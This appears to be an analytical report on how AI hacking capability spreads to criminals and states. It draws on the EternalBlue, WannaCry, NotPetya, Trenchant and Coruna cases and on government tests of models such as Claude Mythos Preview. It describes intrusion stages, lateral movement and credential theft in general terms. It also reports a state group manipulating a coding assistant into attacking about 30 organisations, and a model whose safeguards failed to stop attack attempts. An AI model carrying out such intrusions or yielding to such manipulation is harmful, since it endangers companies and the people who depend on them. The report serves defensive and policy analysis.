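# Cybercriminals and less restrained states as recipients of AI attack tools, and the threat to companies

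## Who might receive AI attack tools, and what restraint means

Breaking into a company's network has usually taken skilled people and a lot of time. AI models can now do much of that work, including finding flaws in software, writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend) and carrying an intrusion through dozens of steps with little human help. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are the best at this, and the few companies that make them try to control who uses this capability. For instance, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI reserves the more permissive version of its GPT-6.2 models for approved security users, whom it monitors. The question is what happens to ordinary companies when this capability spreads from a few careful organisations to others who care less about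 the damage.

Before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) warned that a single person could run campaigns that once required entire teams. Britain's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is more measured. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors' work but leave their goals much the same. If goals change little, who gets a tool matters about as much as how good it is.

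The attacks lagged behind the warnings. In September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Two months later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

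### An intrusion at one company

A furniture wholesaler might have three hundred employees, a web shop and an office network that nobody monitors at night. Attackers would begin with reconnaissance, finding out which of its systems face the internet, what software they run and who works there. Then they would need a way in. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of internet crime, lists the common ones: phishing, unpatched flaws in internet-facing software, insiders, and infostealers, which are malicious programs that collect saved passwords. Attackers can also buy entry from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks in and sells the access to someone else.

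Suppose a sales clerk's stolen password still works. The attackers log in and set up a second way in, in case the clerk changes the password. From the clerk's machine, they look for better credentials, ideally an administrator's. They use those for lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, such as the file server, the accounts system and the backups. According to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, the attackers typically end up taking over the domain, the central system that controls who can log in to what.

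The attackers can then copy the customer and payroll files, or run ransomware, malicious software that encrypts data so that they can demand payment. Often they do both. Europol finds that many victims now pay to stop publication of their data, whereas earlier victims paid to get it decrypted, because companies have become better at coping with lost data than with published data. Good backups would help the wholesaler restore its files but would not stop the attackers from publishing them.

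The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI systems can support attackers at several stages of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared models on this network at a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, from August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no technical skill from the operator. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish all 32 steps, in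 3 of 10 attempts.

The Last Ones was a soft target with a planted route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger controls and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

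AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for those runs, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than the testers intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. No security team was watching, so, as Thesis9 points out, the runs don't show whether the model could have avoided detection or done real damage on a live network. The missing security team is a serious gap in the test if the target is a bank, but a smaller one if it is the furniture wholesaler.

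The test evidence is strongest for the middle of an intrusion, between the first foothold and control of the network. Evidence on gaining entry comes from real incidents. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, and Martin notes that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Evidence on theft comes from a spying campaign in September 2025, in which an AI model found its way to data and copied it out.

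### The recipients

Ransomware groups are the most obvious recipients, and Europol observed more than 120 active brands in 2025. Many run public programmes that almost anyone can join as an affiliate, an attacker who uses the group's software and shares the ransom payments with the group. Qilin, a dominant group that year, lets its affiliates keep 80 to 85 per cent of each ransom. Access to LockBit 5.0, another group's product, costs about $500. These groups compete for affiliates, partly by adding AI functions that every affiliate on the platform can use.

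*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) describes the likely change as "capability packaging", in which many criminals who will never discover a new flaw deep in an operating system can rent a service that adapts public exploits and guides them once they are inside. A few closed groups can find new flaws themselves. Cl0p, for example, has for years exploited zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the vendor has issued a fix.

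Data thieves steal records without encrypting the victim's systems. In May 2025 the group ShinyHunters stole more than a billion customer records by tricking employees into connecting a malicious app to their companies' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. Sellers of exploits and intrusion software may never break into a victim's systems themselves. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) argues that the spread of such commercial tools, including spyware made for governments, has made sophisticated attacks easier to carry out. How much damage a seller tolerates depends mostly on which customers it will sell to.

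State espionage services want information. Kozlowskyj (2025), in *Anthropic AI cyberattacks*, describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labels GTG-1002, manipulated the company's coding assistant into attacking about 30 organisations in a September 2025 campaign. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a small number of the attacks succeeded. North Korea attacks to steal money. Other states, or proxies acting for them, want to cause damage. The standard example is NotPetya, a Russian wiper (malicious software designed to destroy data permanently) that spread far beyond Ukraine in 2017.

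These types overlap. Europol describes states using criminal networks as proxies for data theft, ransomware and attacks that flood a website with traffic. Some of the criminals do not know whom they are serving, while others are coerced or work in exchange for protection from prosecution. States can also buy services from criminals, because so much of cybercrime is for sale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Warns of “Shadow Alliance” Between States and Criminals* (2025) reports the same pattern from an earlier Europol assessment.

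Contractors make it even harder to separate states from criminals. A private firm that breaks into networks for a ministry pursues the ministry's targets but also has to make payroll, and a hacker for hire takes on the aims of whoever is paying. The FBI has also warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, a free attack framework. When a company reads its logs after a break-in, there may be no clear answer to whether the attacker was a state or a criminal.

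### What holds an attacker back

Restraint is whatever makes an attacker limit targets or damage, whether or not the attacker cares about the victim. Its four most important sources are legal review and oversight, fear of retaliation or arrest, the need to stay hidden, and the wish to be paid.

Legal review and oversight restrain people who answer to someone. Authorised security testers, for example, break into networks for a living but stay within the systems the client has agreed to. They do this partly out of professional ethics and partly because the same act outside the agreement can be a crime and would certainly lose them the client. Attackers are not bound by any such agreement, and Martin reports that the NCSC has found them using software originally designed for this kind of testing.

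It is harder to establish whether law restrains states in the same way. Kozlowskyj argues that legal and regulatory barriers slow states in adopting offensive AI, at least at first, while criminals can exploit it immediately. That may hold for some states, but the campaign that prompted the argument was the work of a state-sponsored group. Anthropic called it the first documented AI attack at scale, so at least one state's operators did not wait. Legal restraint is also hard to observe, because governments rarely publish the operations their lawyers turned down.

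There is clearer evidence that fear of arrest restrains criminals. Europol notes that LockBit 5.0 checks a machine's location to avoid infecting Russian-language systems. Its operators probably want to avoid attracting the attention of the Russian police. Arrests can also shut a group down for a time. LAPSUS$, a group that stole data, went dormant after British police arrested several members in 2022, although its name reappeared in August 2025 in an alleged alliance of three hacking groups. States similarly fear retaliation from other states.

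Spies have to stay hidden, which also limits the damage they do. Kozlowskyj's account of the GTG-1002 campaign lists reconnaissance, analysis and the copying of data at technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, but mentions no encryption or destruction. Wrecking the servers would have alerted the victims and ended the flow of information. The need to stay hidden can explain this restraint even if the operators had no concern for the companies.

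Some ransomware groups offer victims assurances because they want to be paid. Play claims to guarantee the secrecy of its deals, which helps it only if future victims believe the promise. Such restraint is inconsistent. Europol cites reports that members of the three-group alliance harass and threaten their victims, with no guarantee that they will stop once they are paid.

Commercial restraint may also weaken as attacks get cheaper. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) models an attacker who uses AI agents (models connected to tools, which take a series of actions towards a goal) and tries to maximise total profit across a large number of very different victims. That attacker would lose little profit by accidentally ruining the furniture wholesaler. A damaged reputation might still hurt, but many ransomware operations are short-lived and soon return under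 a new name. This is an inference from incentives, and it would take actual cases to confirm it.

The same goes for "lower restraint" in general, which describes what an attacker hit, what it spared, and what it did when things went wrong. An attacker's nationality or a label such as "criminal" is not enough to establish it. Play and the three-group alliance both extort companies, but they differ in what they offer a victim who pays. LockBit's language check protects only one set of bystanders. Collateral damage, meaning harm to people or organisations other than the intended target, therefore needs its own evidence in each case, separate from evidence of harm to the target.

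### How the capability spreads

Diffusion, the spread of a capability from the few who first had it to many others, has four main routes.

Attackers can misuse a commercial model, as GTG-1002 did, by manipulating it or by buying access through an illegal reseller. The maker can at least close the accounts once it notices the misuse.

They can download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run beyond the maker's control, and strip out whatever safeguards it has.

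They can obtain tools through theft or a leak. The ransomware group DragonForce, for example, built its products from the leaked code of two rivals, Conti and LockBit.

And they can pick up a free agentic offensive framework, software that directs one or more AI agents through the stages of an attack.

Attackers who rely on open-weight models have to wait for capabilities that closed models already have. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that month. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested it with AISI and found that it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is more capable,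 but closed models have advanced too, and the delay has stayed roughly the same. Anthropic released the closed model Claude Mythos 5 in June, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models performed equally well on three new test networks.

Attackers also combine these routes. The NCSC attributes the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks largely to free frameworks running on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers. It adds that none of the weaknesses under attack are new, and that the agents use tools a typical attacker could already get. The frameworks are also noisy, and so easy to detect, though the agency warns that later ones may be designed for stealth. On this account, AI has so far mostly made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper, which may still put a company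 with an old unpatched server at risk.

Three questions make it possible to compare one case with another:

1. How did the attacker get the tool?
2. What, if anything, held the attacker back?
3. Which of the victim's defences failed?

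## The stolen NSA exploits of 2017 and the attacks that followed

On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a set of Windows attack tools online for anyone to download. The tools came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and computer networks. One of them, EternalBlue, was an exploit that could take over a Windows machine across a network without the user clicking on anything. Within eleven weeks, two states had used EternalBlue in worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and some of the world's largest companies were rebuilding their networks.

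Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the files. eWeek reports that the group first appeared in August 2016, trying to sell exploits, and that several security firms linked these to the Equation Group, a hacking operation with alleged ties to the NSA. The agency has never confirmed that the tools were its own, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said they were in May 2017. Those who came after the Shadow Brokers could get the tools more easily, because the files were free to download and included Fuzzbunch, a program for running the exploits.

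### From fix to attack

On 8 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of Windows tools and listed what was in it. *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (emptywheel, 2017) pointed out that this gave the NSA at least 96 days to warn Microsoft before the tools were released.

Early coverage assumed that the NSA hadn't warned Microsoft. Engadget's *'Shadow Brokers' dump of NSA tools includes new Windows exploits* (2017) described previously unknown exploits arriving just before a holiday weekend. IBTimes UK's *New NSA Windows hacking tools leaked by Shadow Brokers* (2017) quoted Microsoft as saying that nobody except reporters had contacted it about the released material. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it had already fixed most of the flaws. It had fixed the one behind EternalBlue on 14 March, without crediting anyone for finding it. *Microsoft’s Quiet Patching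 of Shadow Brokers’ NSA Hacks Signals Policy Win* (Hackett, 2017) took this as good news about how the government handles such flaws. In May, Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg of the Washington Post reported that the NSA had tipped off Microsoft after learning of the theft.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days from the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | The Shadow Brokers offer the tools for sale | 65 before |
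| 14 March | Microsoft issues the fix | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers release EternalBlue | 31 after |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads worldwide | 59 after |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 after |

WannaCry came 28 days after the leak, and NotPetya 46 days after WannaCry. Time-to-exploit, the interval between a fix and the first known exploitation, depends here on whether the NSA's own use counts. Nakashima and Timberg reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, which makes the interval negative by years. Excluding the NSA, it was about six weeks. A company that installed the fix within a month was safe from EternalBlue before the Shadow Brokers published it, though patching that quickly is still hard for many companies.

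WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself. It searched an infected machine's network and random internet addresses for other Windows machines with the flaw, copied itself to them, encrypted their files and demanded $300. The security firm mnemonic (2017) linked the outbreak to EternalBlue three days later.

An earlier version of WannaCry provides unusually good evidence of how much EternalBlue contributed. Symantec, another security company, found that this almost identical version had been circulating since February 2017 and spread with stolen passwords instead of the exploit. It infected more than 100 computers at one organisation within minutes, but Symantec saw it at only a handful of organisations. With EternalBlue added, WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official inquiry into the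 attack on Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

### Why fixed machines still fell to NotPetya

Microsoft's fix stopped WannaCry completely on any machine that had it. NotPetya was harder to stop because it had other ways of spreading.

NotPetya's operators broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes, and hid the malware in a software update. The first machine infected at each company therefore installed NotPetya as a routine update from a trusted supplier, even if the machine had Microsoft's fix.

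Once inside a company's network, NotPetya used EternalBlue and a related leaked exploit against machines that lacked the fix. It also collected passwords from the memory of each infected machine and used them to log in to others with Windows' ordinary administration tools. These logins looked like an administrator's normal work, and the fix didn't stop them because they relied on valid passwords rather than the flaw it closed. A company that had fixed 299 of its 300 machines could still lose all of them if an administrator had recently logged in to the remaining one.

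At the drug maker Merck, NotPetya's automated lateral movement infected about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to a New Jersey appeals court. It eventually reached more than 40,000. No security team could have read the alerts in that time, let alone acted on them. The defenses that could have helped had to be in place before the attack began: barriers between parts of the network, administrator passwords that worked on only a few machines, and backups the malware couldn't reach.

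The shipping company Maersk nearly lost the data it needed to rebuild its network after NotPetya. About 150 servers ran its domain and served as backups for one another, and the malware wiped all but one of them at nearly the same time. Andy Greenberg wrote in Wired in 2018 that the surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline. Maersk's chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

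### Counting the damage

WannaCry disrupted much of the NHS's work in England, though the NHS was not its specific target. Tripwire's *WannaCry Affected 34% of NHS Trusts in England, Investigation Finds* summarises the audit office's finding that the attack disrupted 81 of 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Another 603 organisations reported infections, 595 of them family doctors' practices. Some of the disrupted trusts were not infected but had shut down systems as a precaution. The audit office identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true number at more than 19,000. The health department later put the cost at £92 million, most of it for IT work after the attack.

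In March and again in April, NHS organisations had received alerts telling them to install the fix. Amyas Morse, then head of the audit office, called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic IT security could have prevented. His statement appears in *NHS cyber attack*, a page by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

NotPetya hit fewer machines and did more financial damage. The usual figure for the total is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to Greenberg. The White House did not publish a breakdown, so nobody outside can check it. Greenberg lists losses at six large companies:

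- Merck: $870 million
- FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express: $400 million
- Saint-Gobain, a French building materials company: $384 million
- Maersk: $300 million
- Mondelez, a food company: $188 million
- Reckitt Benckiser, a consumer goods company: $129 million

These add up to about $2.3 billion, so more than three-quarters of the $10 billion total comes from losses that the list does not itemise. That could be right, since thousands of Ukrainian organisations never had to report their losses to shareholders. But even the itemised figures are uncertain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) puts the combined losses of TNT Express, a Pennsylvania hospital operator and a large American drug maker, presumably Merck, at nearly $1 billion. Greenberg's figures for Merck and FedEx alone come to $1.27 billion, and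 Merck later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. The $10 billion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Merck's insurance claim tested whether a bystander to a state's attack can recover its losses. The company had $1.75 billion of property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and the US government had blamed NotPetya on Russia.

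Merck sued its insurers in New Jersey and won. The trial judge held in December 2021 that a policyholder could reasonably take the war exclusion to mean traditional warfare. He noted that insurers had known for years that states attacked computer networks but hadn't changed the wording. The appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved in some way, and that an attack through an accounting program on companies outside any conflict didn't qualify, however hostile the motive. The insurers still in the case, with about $700 million at stake, settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear it.

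This gives other companies only limited reassurance, because policy wording has since changed. The insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude losses from state-backed attacks severe enough to significantly impair a country's ability to function. The requirement applies to standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023. Cover may now depend on who was behind an attack, which is often unclear.

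### One exploit, four users

At least four kinds of attacker used EternalBlue, and the results differed enormously.

The NSA had the strongest reason to use EternalBlue sparingly, because an exploit for an unknown flaw is valuable only until the vendor learns of the flaw, and every use risks discovery. Nakashima and Timberg reported that officials had debated whether EternalBlue was too dangerous to keep and had kept it because it produced so much intelligence. No public evidence shows that the NSA's own use ever spread out of control, but its restraint could not limit what others did once they had a copy. Even careful use can also let a target copy a tool. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had been using variants of other NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers first appeared, and suggested that the group might have reconstructed them from an NSA attack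 it had observed.

Criminals began using EternalBlue before WannaCry. The security company Proofpoint traced attacks with a program called Adylkuzz to early May 2017, and possibly to 24 April. Adylkuzz used infected computers to generate cryptocurrency but otherwise left them working, because its operators would stop earning money from a computer if the owner noticed the infection and removed it. It also blocked the network service that EternalBlue attacks, to keep rivals out. Proofpoint thought this might have slowed WannaCry.

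The US and British governments attribute WannaCry to North Korea. Almost nothing in its design limited where it spread. It had one kill switch, which may have been accidental. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the address on the evening of the outbreak, which halted most of the damage. He thought the check was probably there to detect researchers' test systems.

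WannaCry also earned only about $140,000, very little for a worldwide attack. Payments went to three shared accounts, so its operators had no reliable way to tell who had paid. An attacker who wanted future victims to pay would have arranged to restore paying victims' files. Some analysts suspect that the worm got out before it was finished. Either way, the operators' wish to be paid did not protect anyone. North Korea's later and far larger thefts have been much more selective.

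According to the indictment that Fry and Rebo (2020) describe in *Summary*, NotPetya was the work of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Its design favoured Ukrainian targets, since it entered through the Ukrainian software M.E.Doc and, unlike WannaCry, did not search the open internet for victims. About three-quarters of the infections that the security company ESET detected were in Ukraine. But many multinationals had a Ukrainian office that ran M.E.Doc and shared a network with the rest of the company. The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack* describes the malware spreading uncontrolled to dozens of unrelated companies. It even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

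NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but it was a wiper, and its operators could neither restore the files nor shut it down remotely. It isn't publicly known whether the GRU misjudged the spread or accepted it. Fear of retaliation didn't prevent the attack, and the United States brought charges more than three years later. The same GRU unit has since carried out further sabotage.

The leak made EternalBlue available to any competent amateur, yet the two most destructive attacks came from states. They already had people who could turn an exploit into a worm, and the leak spared them the work of finding the flaw. The damage then depended on what they built around the exploit and how little they had to lose.

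### Trenchant and Coruna

More recent leaks of government-grade exploits have been quieter. Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the American government and its close allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he sold eight exploit components to a Russian broker. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026).

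Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams copied it to a portable drive, as Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* recounts from court records. His first contract was for about $240,000, and all his contracts together promised him more than $4 million. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, it put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry. He kept selling and signed his last contract, for $500,000, in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft.

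The US Treasury identified the buyer as Operation Zero, whose customers include the Russian government. According to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools* (2026), the Treasury said the firm had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user". Williams had discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, and he sold at least one more tool after that. His lawyer argued that he had picked the tools he thought least likely to do harm, but he had no control over them once he had sold them.

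The harm to the eventual victims is unknown. The $35 million loss that Williams admitted to causing was his employer's, and Zero Day later reported that the judge had set restitution to the two companies at $10 million.

Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, is a case in which investigators could watch the later users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits arranged in five complete chains, each of which takes over a phone step by step when its user visits a web page. Google found it in three sets of hands during 2025:

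- In February a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using parts of it in highly targeted operations.
- In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on many compromised Ukrainian websites, but served it only to selected iPhone users in one area.
- By the end of the year thieves operating from China were running it on a large number of fake financial sites. They attacked visitors wherever they were, and looked for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details.

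Each new user targeted a broader group of people than the last. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm iVerify called it the first mass exploitation of iPhones observed in public.

The origin of the Coruna kit is less certain than its spread. Two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had developed at least part of it, according to *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes iVerify's Rocky Cole calling the tools "very likely" American. Kaspersky (2026) concluded from the code that Coruna was an updated version of a framework from Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign the company had exposed in 2023.

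The public court records don't show that Williams sold Coruna, though the dates would allow it. Google says it doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but it suspects there is an active market in "second hand" exploits. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes another set of iPhone exploits that Google has since found in use by several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups.

Coruna was also old by the time the thieves had it. Almost two years earlier, in January 2024, Apple had fixed the first flaw used in the kit's newest exploit chain, and the kit does not work against current versions of iOS. As with EternalBlue, the widest harm came after a fix existed, to people who hadn't installed it.

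### A leaked exploit and a leaked AI model

EternalBlue is a useful precedent for what might happen if a highly capable AI model escaped its maker's control, though a model would be worse in some ways and easier to contain in others.

The biggest difference is that no single update can protect a machine against a model that finds flaws. EternalBlue depended on one flaw, and a machine with the March update was permanently immune to it. Vendors can fix each new flaw as it comes to light, but whoever holds the model can use it to look for another. The harm depends on how many flaws are left to find and who finds them first. Defenders can run the same kind of model on their own software, whereas a copy of EternalBlue helped them with only one flaw.

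AI attacks cost more to run than the 2017 worms did, which favours defenders. EternalBlue was small enough to travel inside a worm, and each infected machine attacked the next at no cost to the attacker. A frontier model needs expensive specialised chips, so it can't yet copy itself onto an office PC and keep attacking from there. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the AI Security Institute's hardest test network cost $168. At that price, attacking 10,000 companies would cost about $1.7 million and need a lot of computing capacity at once, while WannaCry reached far more than 10,000 machines without those costs. An attacker can avoid much of this cost by having the model write a worm that spreads on its own.

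If the model runs on the maker's own servers, the maker can also cut the attacker off by closing the account. This is a little like registering WannaCry's web address, because it takes away something the attack depends on. It doesn't work for an open-weight model or for stolen model files on the attacker's own machines. It also doesn't recall exploits the model has already written. Like EternalBlue, they remain usable, and attackers can copy and sell them long after the account is closed.

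NotPetya's use of passwords may be the closest parallel to AI attack tools. No fix existed for this technique, which followed a set routine and worked only because so many networks were arranged in the same careless way. In tests, AI agents also look for credentials and use them to reach the next machine, but they can try something else when the first attempt fails. They are far slower than NotPetya, so a company with a security team has hours to notice them. Limits on administrator accounts and barriers inside the network would hinder both.

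Microsoft also had a warning before the 2017 leak that would be hard to repeat if an AI model were stolen. The NSA knew which tools it had lost, so it could tell Microsoft which flaw to fix, and Microsoft released the fix 31 days before the leak. A company whose model was stolen could not tell software makers which flaws to fix, because the flaws would depend on which software the thieves used it on. The nearest equivalent would be to run the model on widely used software before anyone else could and report the flaws it found. That would protect only the programs it checked in time, and only on machines whose owners installed the fixes.

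## Claude Mythos and how long a restricted capability stays restricted

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release to the public because of its skill at attacking software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could fix flaws in widely used programs first. The programme could only give them a temporary head start, which lasted at most about seven months before anyone could download an open-weight model of similar ability. One unauthorised group was already using Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement.

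### What Anthropic announced

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes the model's skill at attacking software to its general skill at writing and reasoning about code. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

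One of the flaws Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

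Anthropic gave two reasons for holding the model back. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It also didn't yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it wanted to try new ones on a less capable model first.

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and many partners had already had access for several weeks. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Participants reached the model through Anthropic or one of three cloud companies, so they could use it without having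 a copy of its files.

A programme with about fifty members can protect millions of companies outside it, as long as the flaws that Mythos Preview finds are in software that the members make. A furniture wholesaler, for example, would never have received an invitation to join, but it runs Windows and a web browser, and it can install the fix when Microsoft or Google repairs a flaw that the model found.

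### The government tests

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two ways in which AISI tested the model. The first used capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained puzzles in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI sorts these tasks by the experience a person would need, which is typically ten years or more for expert tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of its attempts at expert tasks, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. No model could complete any expert task before April 2025.

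Puzzles like these test one skill at a time, whereas an intrusion requires dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore also ran the model on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which the attacker starts with a foothold. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, just over half. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps across all its attempts.

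The simulation had no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not tell from the test whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

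These figures were out of date within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5, another model from April, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, as many as Mythos Preview had at first.

AISI also estimates the longest task, measured in human expert time, that the best models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by so much that the test could barely measure their abilities. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

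### How big a jump was it?

Many security practitioners were calmer than the governments hurriedly consulting banks about the risk. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about its effects in practice. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users found results depended on people who could direct the model and check its work.

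The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit for a known flaw, two skills that the public argument had treated as one.

Mythos Preview was a big advance in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into a single score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they used results from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several of the older tests.

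The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Glasswing had also just put up to $100 million of computing into the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a startup, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

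The most useful case is probably curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at this than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage is that it saves people time by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. The curl figures don't obviously support the claim about false alarms, although the maintainers themselves thought there had been few.

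The finding about exploits matters more for a company that is slow to install updates. A fix shows attackers roughly where the flaw was, so a model that is good at writing exploits is useful to them even if it never finds a flaw itself.

### Fable 5 and the models after it

Anthropic released two successors on 9 June, two months after the announcement. According to mythos.one, an unofficial site about the models, anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but it passed high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 lifted those safeguards in some fields for trusted partners.

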